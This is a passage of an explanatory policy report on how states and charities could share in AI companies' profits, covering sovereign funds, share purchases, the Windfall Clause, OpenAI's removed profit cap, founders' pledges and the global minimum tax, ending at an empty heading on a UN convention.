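Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds the country's oil wealth, but the state collected that wealth through a 78 percent tax on oil profits and direct stakes in many oil fields. Norway can tax at that rate because oil companies can't take the oil with them if they leave, whereas an AI developer can train its next model in another country. The closest equivalent in AI is a site with plentiful power, but the rent from such a site is much smaller than the value of the companies that use it.

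Norway was also able to take its time, because oil in the ground does not go out of date the way a model does.

The two funds would also carry different risks. Norway invests its oil money abroad in thousands of companies, so a fall in the oil price does not wipe out its savings. The Sanders fund would hold only AI companies, whose shares already support tax revenue in places such as California. A crash in those shares would reduce the fund's payouts and ordinary tax revenue at the same time.

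A large population also limits how much each person could gain. Even with $7 trillion, the Sanders fund would hold only about $20,000 per American. Alaska's oil fund, another of Sanders's examples, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, down from $3,284 in 2022.

### Buying shares on the market

A country with no AI companies of its own cannot require foreign ones to pay tax in shares, but it can buy their shares. Buying shares avoids the tariff threats that digital services taxes provoke. The United States also generally does not tax foreign governments on dividends or gains from small holdings of American shares.

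Early buyers have made large gains. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined a funding round in September 2025 that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Eight months later the company was worth more than five times as much, although some of the increase came from new investors' money. A country that bought at the May 2026 price paid for all the growth that investors already expected.

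Buying now can still make sense as insurance. Suppose a country that produces $500 billion a year fears that AI will reduce its wage tax revenue by $10 billion a year. To replace that revenue with a fund that pays out 4 percent a year, it would need $250 billion. If AI shares triple in value as wages fall, the country would have to buy about $83 billion of them today.

This is expensive insurance, since $83 billion is about 17 percent of the country's output. If the government borrows the money at 4 percent, it pays $3.3 billion a year in interest whether or not AI succeeds. If the shares lose half their value, it loses about $42 billion. AI could also reduce wages without making these shares more valuable, for example if competition between models drives down prices. The country would then lose tax revenue and have no gains to replace it.

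A government that already has an investment fund can make a smaller version of this bet at little extra cost. According to Zuckerman, seven technology companies with large AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed companies. A fund that buys the whole index therefore has a large stake in companies investing in AI, and also owns others that might gain from using it. Borrowing to buy AI shares after such a rise looks unwise for a government with no savings.

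The value of foreign owners' shares also depends on American politics. Under the Sanders bill, a foreign government's shares would lose half their value, as would everyone else's.

### Would the state regulate its own companies?

A government that profits from AI companies may hesitate to restrain them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2 percent of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A safety rule that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $6 billion. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want a fund partly to protect themselves from regulation and competition. News of OpenAI's offer came while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, so the company had an obvious reason to seek the government's favour.

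Corporate tax creates a similar conflict. The United States already takes up to 21 percent of American companies' profits, which gives it a larger interest in them than a 2 percent stake would. But the tax applies to every company, while a stake in one developer gives the government a reason to favour that developer over its competitors. If all the leading developers contributed equally, as OpenAI reportedly suggested, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would still gain from rules that kept out new competitors or free models.

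Separating the fund from the regulators also helps. Norway's central bank manages the country's fund, and an American fund could hold non-voting shares under an independent board. The finance ministry would still want the payouts, but it could not give the companies orders directly.

Sanders, by contrast, would use the shares to control the companies. The commission's directors could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. A shareholder can collect dividends and still vote, so Cameron goes too far in objecting that a government must sell its shares, and give up control, to get cash. But a commission that slowed AI development would probably reduce the payments households had come to expect, and they would complain to politicians. Congress can regulate AI without public ownership, so a fund meant to raise money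 would do better to hold non-voting shares.

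## Can AI companies bind themselves in advance to share a windfall?

A company can sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, but once the profits look likely, the company has a strong reason to escape or renegotiate it. OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, then removed the cap in 2025 as it raised more money. AI companies and their founders have so far made promises that benefit charities, and a state that wants a share would have to negotiate its own contract.

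### How the windfall clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign such a contract with a charity or fund. Each year the developer would pay a share of its pre-tax profit, at rates that rise as that profit grows relative to world output. The table shows the paper's illustrative rates, with dollar amounts based on current world output of roughly $120 trillion.

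| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2 percent of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent of the next 0.9 and 20 percent of the last 1:

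0 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.209 percent of world output.

That is about a tenth of its profit. In today's dollars, it would pay $251 billion out of $2.4 trillion.

In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1 percent. The AI boom has since pushed other companies above 0.1 percent, but they would owe very little. Alphabet's 2025 US profit of $144.4 billion is $24.4 billion above the first threshold, so it would owe $244 million, plus 1 percent of its foreign profit. Its federal tax for that year was $11.4 billion. South Korea's finance ministry expects Samsung and SK hynix to make a combined operating profit of about $470 billion in 2026. At least one of them should therefore make $235 billion or more and owe at least $1.15 billion.

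A developer could also make its owners very rich without owing much under the clause. In the more demanding of Peterson's two cases, Anthropic needs to keep about $368 billion a year in ten years' time to justify its May valuation. It would owe $2.5 billion of that, less than 1 percent, and even less if the world economy had grown by then. O'Keefe and colleagues intended the clause for profits larger than any company has ever made, so it is a poor way to share the fortunes that already exist.

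### Why the promise has to come early

Directors must act in their company's interest, and giving away $251 billion would be hard to defend when the payment fell due. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts usually defer to directors but expect gifts to be reasonable. They once upheld a gift that the parties valued at between 7 and 17 percent of the company's net income.

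O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. They compare the promise to share options. Investors valued Facebook at about $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. Nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. If anyone had known, they would have been absurd pay.

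"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting at 10 percent a year, it estimates that the promise would cost $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The usual discounting formula gives about $1.1 billion, which is still modest for a large company.

In return, the company might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. Companies have made such offers before. In 1946 Union Minière, which had profited hugely from selling uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

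The promise is much more expensive for a company that already expects to succeed. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of owing $251 billion a year from 2036. At the same discount rate, signing would cost it about $213 billion today, more than a fifth of Anthropic's May valuation. The developer's directors would struggle to show that better publicity was worth that much. The best time for the leading developers to sign was probably around 2020, and none of them appears to have done so.

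### Counting the whole group's profit

The clause applies to the whole group's worldwide profit, so a developer could not reduce its payment by selling model rights cheaply to an Irish subsidiary. The parent's loss and the subsidiary's gain cancel out in the group's accounts, so whoever receives the payment does not need to know what the rights were worth.

The parent company has to sign the contract, or the contract has to cover every company under the same control. Otherwise the developer could move profit to a parent or sister company that never promised to share it.

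Paying dividends first would not reduce what the company owes either, because the clause counts profit before dividends are taken out. O'Keefe and colleagues add that Delaware companies can pay dividends only from what remains after their debts, which include any payment due under the clause.

A company can still reduce the group's profit by spending more. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of unnecessary investment. Wasting a dollar to avoid a 20-cent payment makes no sense, but spending it on extra pay for executives who are also large shareholders might make sense. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider basing the clause on the company's market value, which managers could not push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

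### Selling the windfall before it arrives

A developer could also avoid the clause by selling its AI to a company that has not signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so the developer would owe a share of it under the clause. Selling the AI for less than it is worth would hurt the developer's shareholders.

To test this, suppose the rights to a model are worth $3 trillion and the developer has no other profit that year. The table uses today's brackets and ignores tax.

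| Sale | Owed under the clause | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $3tn to an unrelated buyer | $371bn | $2.63tn |
| $1tn to an unrelated buyer | $9bn | $0.99tn |
| $100bn to a new company with the same shareholders | Nothing | $3tn |

The reply works for the first two sales, because nobody would give up $2 trillion of the price to save $362 billion. In the third sale, the same shareholders own both companies, so the buyer gains whatever the seller loses through the low price. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a deal could break the duty to perform a contract in good faith or count as an unlawful attempt to avoid a debt. A well-written clause would also bind any company with largely the same owners.

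An honest sale at full price can also defeat the clause. Suppose everyone agrees that an early model has a 3 percent chance of being worth $3 trillion and is otherwise worthless. A fair price is then $90 billion, which falls in the bracket where nothing is due. If the model succeeds, the whole windfall goes to a buyer that is not bound by the clause. A flat percentage would collect its share through the sale price, but rates that start at zero can miss it entirely. To prevent this, the contract would have to require any buyer of important AI assets to take on the clause, which would lower the price and make developers less willing to sign. The contract still could not bind researchers who leave to start a new company.

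### Could a rich company outspend its contract?

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike objected that the people who write the clause would have far less money than the company that later wants to escape it. A company making $11 trillion a year, he argued, could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to avoid one year's payment. Even if the drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. He could find no court case in which spending was nearly that unequal. When McDonald's sued two activists for libel in 1990, it spent less than a thousand times as much as they did.

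His figure is too high for the brackets above. A company with a profit of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it should not spend more than that to avoid paying. But the gap would still be 200,000 to one.

One reply is that extra lawyers soon stop making much difference, because a case also depends on the evidence, the wording of the contract and the judge. The recipient would not be poor by then either, and a charity with a good claim to $2 trillion could offer its lawyers a share of the winnings. American states did something similar when they sued the tobacco companies, and their lawyers earned more than $8 billion in fees from a settlement of $206 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest making the company pay the recipient's legal fees and share any AI that would give the company an advantage in court.

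These replies help with the lawsuit but not with the drafting. If the people who drafted the contract on a small budget missed a loophole, the recipient's expensive lawyers could not fix it years later. A company with trillions at stake might also find it cheaper to lobby for a law that cancels the contract.

### What an English court would award

Google DeepMind is based in London, and companies around the world often choose English law for their contracts. Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that directors could safely sign a windfall clause under English law. English courts let directors do what they honestly believe will help the company succeed, and intervene only when no reasonable director could have made the same decision. Directors could probably justify the clause on the grounds that it would improve recruitment and reduce political risk.

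Bridge worries most about what happens when a company breaks the promise. If the windfall has already arrived and the company refuses to pay, the recipient can sue for a known sum. The recipient is in a weaker position if the company gives away or sells the technology before earning much from it. The court then has to estimate what the recipient lost, and it may ignore a chance it considers pure speculation.

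Suppose the payments would be worth $100 billion if the windfall came. The company's researchers think the chance is 50 percent, so keeping the promise costs the company $50 billion on average. The judge thinks the chance is 1 percent, so breaking the promise costs only $1 billion in damages. Directors found the promise easy to sign because a windfall seemed unlikely, and the damages are low for the same reason.

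A court can sometimes order a company to do what it promised instead of paying damages. It is unlikely to do so when money seems an adequate substitute, or when an innocent buyer already owns the technology. A promise to hand over a special class of shares would be easier to enforce, because the recipient could not buy those shares elsewhere. For most English companies, shareholders would have to approve the issue and, by a 75 percent vote, waive their right to buy the new shares first. DeepMind would have no trouble with this because Alphabet owns all of it.

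Competition law is a smaller risk. If developers publicly urged each other to sign, the British regulator could treat this as coordination between competitors, which would void the contracts. Bridge thinks this unlikely, but notes that a company facing a huge payment might gladly accept a fine to be released from the contract.

Bridge advises developers outside England not to choose English law for the clause, and advises English developers to look for a better law elsewhere. Bridge planned to study several other countries but shelved the project in 2023, so it is unclear whether any of their laws would be much better.

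### Would competitors sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a more hopeful account of why companies might join. In its model, developers race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, equal to the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every developer with nothing. More safety slows a developer down. Losing the race is bad but not as bad as a disaster, and *e* measures how bad it is on a scale from 0 to 1.

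When all the developers know each other's strength and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose the winner has promised to give away a share τ of the prize. Developers like this less than keeping the money, and *d* measures how much less, from 0 (just as good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The promise makes winning matter less, because it multiplies *e* by

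(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0.3, *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.29 and the leader's safety rises to 0.68. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more than the money given away. In a typical race between two developers, Bova and colleagues find that both would promise to give away the entire prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. Developers are more willing to make such a promise when the race is more dangerous.

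The result depends on strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company, perhaps in another country, can block it by refusing. Bova and colleagues also assume that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A developer that expected to make trillions safely, or a leader so far ahead that it could be fully safe and still win, would have no such reason to join.

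In the model, gifts must also be much larger than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed to make the leader substantially safer. Under their brackets, a company with a profit equal to 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of that profit. If τ is 0.1 in the example, the leader's safety rises only from 0.40 to 0.43.

Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible because developers would rarely want to leave it during the race, even after learning who is ahead. But the winner has the most reason to break its promise after the race, when it has survived the risk of disaster and only has to pay. In their model, Bova and colleagues simply assume that it does.

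### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise when it created a for-profit company in 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports. Without the change, SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion. The cap was therefore easy to promise in 2019, when few people expected it to matter, but keeping it put funding at risk once investors thought they might reach it.

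The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Fortune (2025) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI does not say how many shares that would be.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that under the old rules investors and staff would have kept the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the nonprofit would have received the rest. The table leaves out the warrant and any new shares.

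| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn | Nothing | $130bn |
| $1.35tn | $350bn | $351bn |
| $5tn | $4tn | $1.3tn |

The Foundation does better with the stake if OpenAI is merely very successful, but it would have done better with the cap in the extreme case the cap was designed for. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts Mowshowitz's argument, made before the restructuring, that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The warrant gives back some of what the Foundation lost, but only if the shares do extremely well by 2040.

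The nonprofit entitled to the excess profit also controlled the company, so it could agree to give that profit up. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. They won concessions after months of scrutiny, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*, but still allowed the profit cap to be removed. The Foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors, which is more power than most shareholders have. However, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so they would be poorly placed to oppose the company in a dispute over money.

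The Foundation was the largest American charity by assets at the end of 2025, with holdings worth about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of those assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received the shares only in October and had about $14 million at the start of the year. In the past eight months it has approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

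In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the OpenAI Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no deadline. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. It is not classed as a private foundation, so it can delay spending the money.

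### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Unlike the windfall clause, the pledge does not depend on the company reaching an enormous profit. The founders can keep control of the company while giving this wealth away, because their controlling share is not part of the pledge.

Public pledges are generally not legally binding. One example is the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth. The Founders Pledge, which O'Keefe and colleagues also cite, legally binds entrepreneurs to donate part of what they earn from selling their shares. An Anthropic founder who signed a similar contract, or moved shares into a charity, would find it hard to change course. Without either step, the main penalty for breaking the pledge would be embarrassment.

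Giving shares away can also reduce tax revenue. If a Californian founder donates $8 billion of shares that cost almost nothing to acquire, instead of selling them, the federal government loses about $1.9 billion in tax and California about $1.1 billion. The public may well benefit more from the gift than from the tax, but the founder chooses which cause it supports.

### Who could demand the money?

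| Promise | What triggers payment | Who can enforce it | What a state is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | The charity or fund that signed the contract | Nothing, unless it signed |
| OpenAI's cap, until 2025 | Investors reaching their maximum return | The OpenAI nonprofit, under the eye of attorneys general | Nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Dividends, share sales or the warrant | The Foundation against the company; attorneys general against the Foundation | Nothing beyond ordinary taxes |
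| Anthropic founders' pledge | The founders' own decision | Nobody, unless they signed a binding contract | Nothing |

An attorney general can make a charity use its money for its stated purpose, but cannot claim that money to pay for schools or pensions. The windfall clause could even reduce federal revenue, because American companies can deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of their taxable income. The company that pays $251 billion out of a $2.4 trillion profit could cut its federal tax by up to $50 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the clause to replace taxes, and would let a fair worldwide tax replace the clause. They prefer private recipients partly because governments spend most of their money at home, while a charity could help people in countries with no AI companies to tax.

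A government can, however, ask a company to promise it a share of future gains when the company needs something from it. American cities that help pay for sports stadiums sometimes require the team's owner to share the gain if the team is later sold at a large profit. A country that offers an AI developer scarce electricity or public land could ask for a share of the whole corporate group's profit above some threshold. The threshold would have to be well below $120 billion for the country to receive any money soon. The country should insist that the parent company sign the agreement, since the subsidiary that runs the data centre may never earn much. A small country could not demand a large share, but its claim would not depend on where the developer later booked its profit.

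## Can governments agree not to undercut one another?

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, and about 60 countries and territories now apply at least part of it. The tax has raised some money and may have helped to stop the long fall in corporate tax rates. But since January 2026, multinationals based in the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, have been exempt from two of its three collection rules. Countries can still use the third to tax the profits those multinationals book on their territory. Plans to tax billionaires jointly or to divide profits by sales remain proposals.

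### Why countries undercut one another

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each home to companies that together earn $100 billion a year in profit. In each country, $40 billion of that profit has to stay and $60 billion goes wherever the tax rate is lower. The table shows what the two countries collect at rates of 25 and 20 percent.

| | B charges 25% | B charges 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 25% | A $25bn, B $25bn | A $10bn, B $32bn |
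| A charges 20% | A $32bn, B $10bn | A $20bn, B $20bn |

Whatever B does, A collects more by charging 20 percent. B is in the same position, so both cut their rates and collect $20 billion each, although each would have collected $25 billion if neither had cut.

A promise to stay at 25 percent doesn't prevent undercutting, because each country gains by breaking it. Letting each country tax the profits its companies move abroad helps more. If A charges 20 percent, B can charge its own companies the other 5 points on profits they book in A. B's companies then save nothing by moving profits to A, so A collects only $20 billion from its own companies, instead of the $25 billion it would have collected at 25 percent.

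The table assumes that the countries are equally large. A tiny country whose own companies earn $1 billion would collect $250 million at 25 percent. If it charged 5 percent and attracted $60 billion from B, it would collect about $3 billion. It could not collect as much under any agreement on high rates, so an agreement has to work without the consent of tax havens.

A country's tax cuts can also harm countries that lose no profits to it. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2026 that debt-financed tax cuts raise interest rates worldwide and crowd out investment abroad, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*.

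### How the global minimum tax works

The global minimum tax applies to groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. For each country where it operates, a group divides the tax it owes there by its profit there. If this effective rate is below 15 percent, the group owes

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − deduction).

In 2026 the deduction is 9.4 percent of the group's payroll in that country plus 7.4 percent of the book value of its tangible assets there. Both percentages will gradually fall to 5 percent by 2033.

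Suppose a South Korean AI developer has a payroll of $200 million and books $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes that profit at 5 percent. The table shows how the top-up changes if the developer also owns data centres there and its profit stays the same.

| Data centres owned there | Deduction | Top-up tax | Total tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19m | $998m | 15.0% |
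| $10bn | $759m | $924m | 14.2% |
| $50bn | $3.72bn | $628m | 11.3% |

The deduction saves a developer $74 million a year on a new $10 billion data centre, about as much as an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax on its chips would. The saving shrinks as the chips lose value, unless the developer replaces them. A developer that buys computing power from a cloud company generally can't claim the deduction, because the cloud company owns the chips.

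The deduction is fairly close to the 8 percent normal return in the earlier examples, so the top-up falls mainly on rent. But the deduction applies to all of the group's profit in the country, including profit from model rights unrelated to the data centre. A developer that books its licence income in a low-tax country therefore has a reason to build its data centre there too.

### Who collects the top-up

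The low-tax country can collect the top-up tax through a local minimum tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it. If neither does, a backup rule lets other countries where the group operates share the tax in proportion to the group's staff and tangible assets in each.

| Parent company's country | Low-tax country has a local minimum tax | Low-tax country has none |
|---|---|---|
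| South Korea | Low-tax country collects | South Korea collects |
| China, which has not adopted the rules | Low-tax country collects | Countries with the backup rule share the money |
| United States, since 2026 | Low-tax country collects | Nobody collects under the global rules, but the US minimum tax applies |

In the South Korean example, the low-tax country can't save the developer any money by refusing the top-up, so it may as well collect it. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds some evidence that countries reason this way. A country is nearly 8 percentage points more likely to have a local minimum tax when the share of its ten largest investor countries that tax their own groups' foreign profits is 10 percentage points higher. Fourteen of the 22 tax havens in the sample had a local minimum tax by 2026.

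Most countries and territories have adopted none of the three rules. Of 218, Koch and colleagues count 33 that have all three and another 30 that have one or two. The United States, China and India have none. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, which have no corporate income tax, have none either.

### What the American exemption covers

The exemption came out of a threat by Congress, which in 2025 drafted what critics called a "revenge tax" on investors from countries with taxes it considered unfair. After Congress dropped the proposal, the G7 countries announced that American multinationals would get separate treatment, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). The 147 countries that jointly negotiate these rules approved the details in January 2026.

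The official text, OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), lets groups based in a country with suitable minimum taxes of its own opt out of both the parent-country rule and the backup rule for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Only the United States qualifies so far, and the rules still apply to its groups for 2024 and 2025 (EY, 2026).

Local minimum taxes still apply to every group, including American ones. The United States must also credit its companies for those taxes on the same terms as for other foreign taxes. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary therefore owes Ireland 15 percent. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* that Ireland expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term.

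The exemption matters more where there is no local minimum tax. If an American developer books $10 billion of income in the Cayman Islands, it owes up to 12.6 percent, or $1.26 billion, under the US minimum tax. It would have owed about $1.5 billion under the global rules. The gap can be much larger because the US tax is based on a group's combined foreign income, while the global minimum applies to each country separately.

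Suppose the same developer also earns $10 billion in Germany and pays 30 percent there. The US minimum tax on the combined $20 billion is $2.52 billion. The developer gets credit for 90 percent of its $3 billion of German tax, or $2.7 billion, so it owes the United States nothing and its Cayman profit goes untaxed.

The exemption also protects profits made in the United States, on which other countries could otherwise have collected a top-up through the backup rule. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia together owed 7 percent in federal tax on their US profits for 2025. Their rate under the global rules would be higher, because those rules largely count tax postponed by fast write-offs as paid. To qualify for the exemption, a country has to show no material risk of its groups paying less than 15 percent overall, but the test covers them all together, so one very profitable AI company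 could pay far less without affecting the result.

Countries still have a good reason to tax American groups locally. A local tax of up to 14 percent often costs such a group nothing, because 90 percent of it can be credited against the US minimum tax. At 14 percent, the credit is 12.6 percent, which cancels the US tax. The money goes to the host country instead of the US Treasury. A group like the one with German profits is an exception, because its credits have already reduced its US tax to zero.

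The countries plan to review the arrangement by 2029. They will check whether companies have moved their headquarters to avoid tax or booked more profit in low-tax countries without a local minimum tax. They have promised to act on any substantial risks they find, but they have not agreed on what they would do.

### What the minimum tax has raised

The first revenue estimates are well below the forecasts. Thomas of Reuters reports that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue. An OECD forecast from early 2024 had put the eventual gain at 6.5 to 8.1 percent.

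OECD (2026) forecasts a long-run gain of 3.2 to 5.4 percent, taking the American exemption into account. The exemption probably explains part of the drop from the earlier forecast, but so do newer data and the number of countries that never adopted the rules. The difference between the forecasts therefore doesn't measure the cost of the exemption.

*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Hugger, O'Reilly and Contreras, 2026) produced the 2024 estimate by comparing groups just above the €750 million revenue threshold with groups just below it. Effective tax rates rose by about 1.7 percentage points for the groups the tax covered, with no clear fall in their investment or employment. The comparison is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the tax, but Alphabet is hundreds of times larger than a company near the threshold and may respond differently.

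In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) thinks the damage to investment is still to come. He applies other research on how taxes affect investment to the 1.7-point increase and estimates that investment will fall by about 8 percent. That seems too pessimistic because, as he partly acknowledges, the deduction for tangible assets protects much of the return on new buildings and machines. He is right that one year is too short to rule out an effect, and that the protection will weaken as the deduction shrinks.

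Michel also argues that exempting American groups has not materially weakened the tax, since the estimated effect on tax rates was larger when the sample left those groups out. But no country applied the backup rule in 2024, and 31 did in 2025, so the 2024 results cannot show what countries lost by giving up its use against American groups.

Nobody has yet measured the effect on profit shifting. OECD models suggest that profit shifting will fall by 23 to 45 percent and that effective tax rates in the low-tax countries through which companies route investment will rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points.

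Tax havens have so far gained from the new rules. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large increases in revenue (Speck 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*). Guernsey's treasury chief said that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. This suggests that many companies are still booking profits there, so the countries where their customers live may collect no more than before.

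### Have countries replaced low rates with subsidies?

Average corporate tax rates fell for decades but have risen a little since the 2021 agreement. The averages in the table come from Koch and colleagues.

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 countries | 31.5% | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| OECD countries | 24.7% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Tax havens | 13.5% | 13.3% | 14.6% |

The agreement may have helped raise rates, but governments also needed money after the pandemic. Britain announced its increase from 19 to 25 percent seven months before the agreement, and that increase accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of the rise in the G7 average. The agreement's influence is clearer in Bermuda, which introduced a 15 percent corporate tax in 2025 only for groups above the €750 million threshold and explicitly linked it to the global rules. Ireland and Hungary kept their rates of 12.5 and 9 percent,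 but both added a local minimum tax for large groups.

Countries that can no longer offer large groups a very low tax rate have begun to offer them tax credits. The rules favour refundable credits, which the government pays out in cash if a company owes too little tax to use them. Suppose a subsidiary earns $1 billion, owes $150 million in tax and gets a $50 million credit. An ordinary credit cuts its tax to $100 million, so it owes a $50 million top-up and gains nothing. A refundable credit counts as income instead, so the subsidiary has paid $150 million on $1.05 billion, or 14.3 percent, and owes a top-up of at most $7.5 million. It keeps at least $42.5 million of the credit.

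Koch and colleagues report that Ireland, Singapore, Belgium, the Netherlands and several other countries have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify for this treatment. Bermuda created new credits in the same year as its new tax.

The January 2026 package makes subsidies easier still. A country can now give tax incentives worth up to 5.5 percent of a group's payroll or of the yearly loss in value of its tangible assets, whichever is larger, without triggering a top-up tax. The $10 billion data centre described earlier loses $1.4 billion of value a year, so the limit is $77 million. An alternative limit, 1 percent of the assets' book value, would allow $100 million while the data centre is new. The incentive has to depend on what the group spends or physically produces, so a low tax rate on licence income doesn't qualify.

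Governments can therefore still compete for data centres, but they have less to gain from offering low rates on profits from model rights. That is an improvement if the main worry is profit shifting, but it doesn't help a state that wants to tax computing power.

### How countries ended much of bank secrecy

Governments have cooperated more successfully against hidden bank accounts. A French resident with an undeclared account in Switzerland used to be fairly safe, because the French tax office had to ask about a particular person to learn anything. Since 2017, more than 100 countries have joined a system in which banks report foreign customers' balances and income to their own government, which passes the information to the customers' home countries every year.

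Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that the system had reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by about 11.5 percent. A 2019 OECD study put the reduction at 22 percent. Neither figure measures the extra tax governments collected, because some owners moved their money to other hiding places and others had declared it all along.

Havens gave up secrecy under pressure. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on many payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. Every large bank needed access to American markets, and once banks had built the reporting systems, other governments could demand the same information. Agreement was also easier because governments only had to share information and could still set their own tax rates.

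The United States never joined the wider system, and it gives other countries less information than it receives. Casi and her colleagues found signs that some of the money moved to the United States. As with the minimum tax, the country with the most power to enforce an agreement was able to stay out of it.

Bank reporting helps France find the foreign accounts of an AI founder who lives in Paris, but it doesn't help France tax a founder who has moved to Dubai, or tax the rise in value of unsold shares.

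### A minimum tax on billionaires

In a 2024 report for Brazil, then chair of the G20 group of large economies, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed requiring billionaires to pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. A founder with $10 billion who paid $20 million in income tax would owe another $180 million. Zucman estimated that the minimum tax would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people.

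Billionaires could avoid the tax by moving to a country that did not take part. Zucman suggested that participating countries strengthen their exit taxes or keep taxing people for some years after they leave. If the founder moved to a country that charged only $50 million, the old country would collect the remaining $150 million. This works like the top-up for companies, so not every country has to join.

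The G20 promised in 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, but it did not adopt the 2 percent minimum, and no agreement on a minimum has followed. In February 2025, the lower house of the French parliament approved a national version for fortunes above €100 million. It would have covered people for five years after they left France. The Senate rejected it that June, and the lower house voted down a similar proposal in October.

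An agreement would matter less for taxing American AI founders than for taxing others, because the United States can tax its citizens wherever they live without one. If other countries adopted the tax without the United States, they would tax AI founders in Paris or London but miss most of the largest fortunes.

### The United Nations convention

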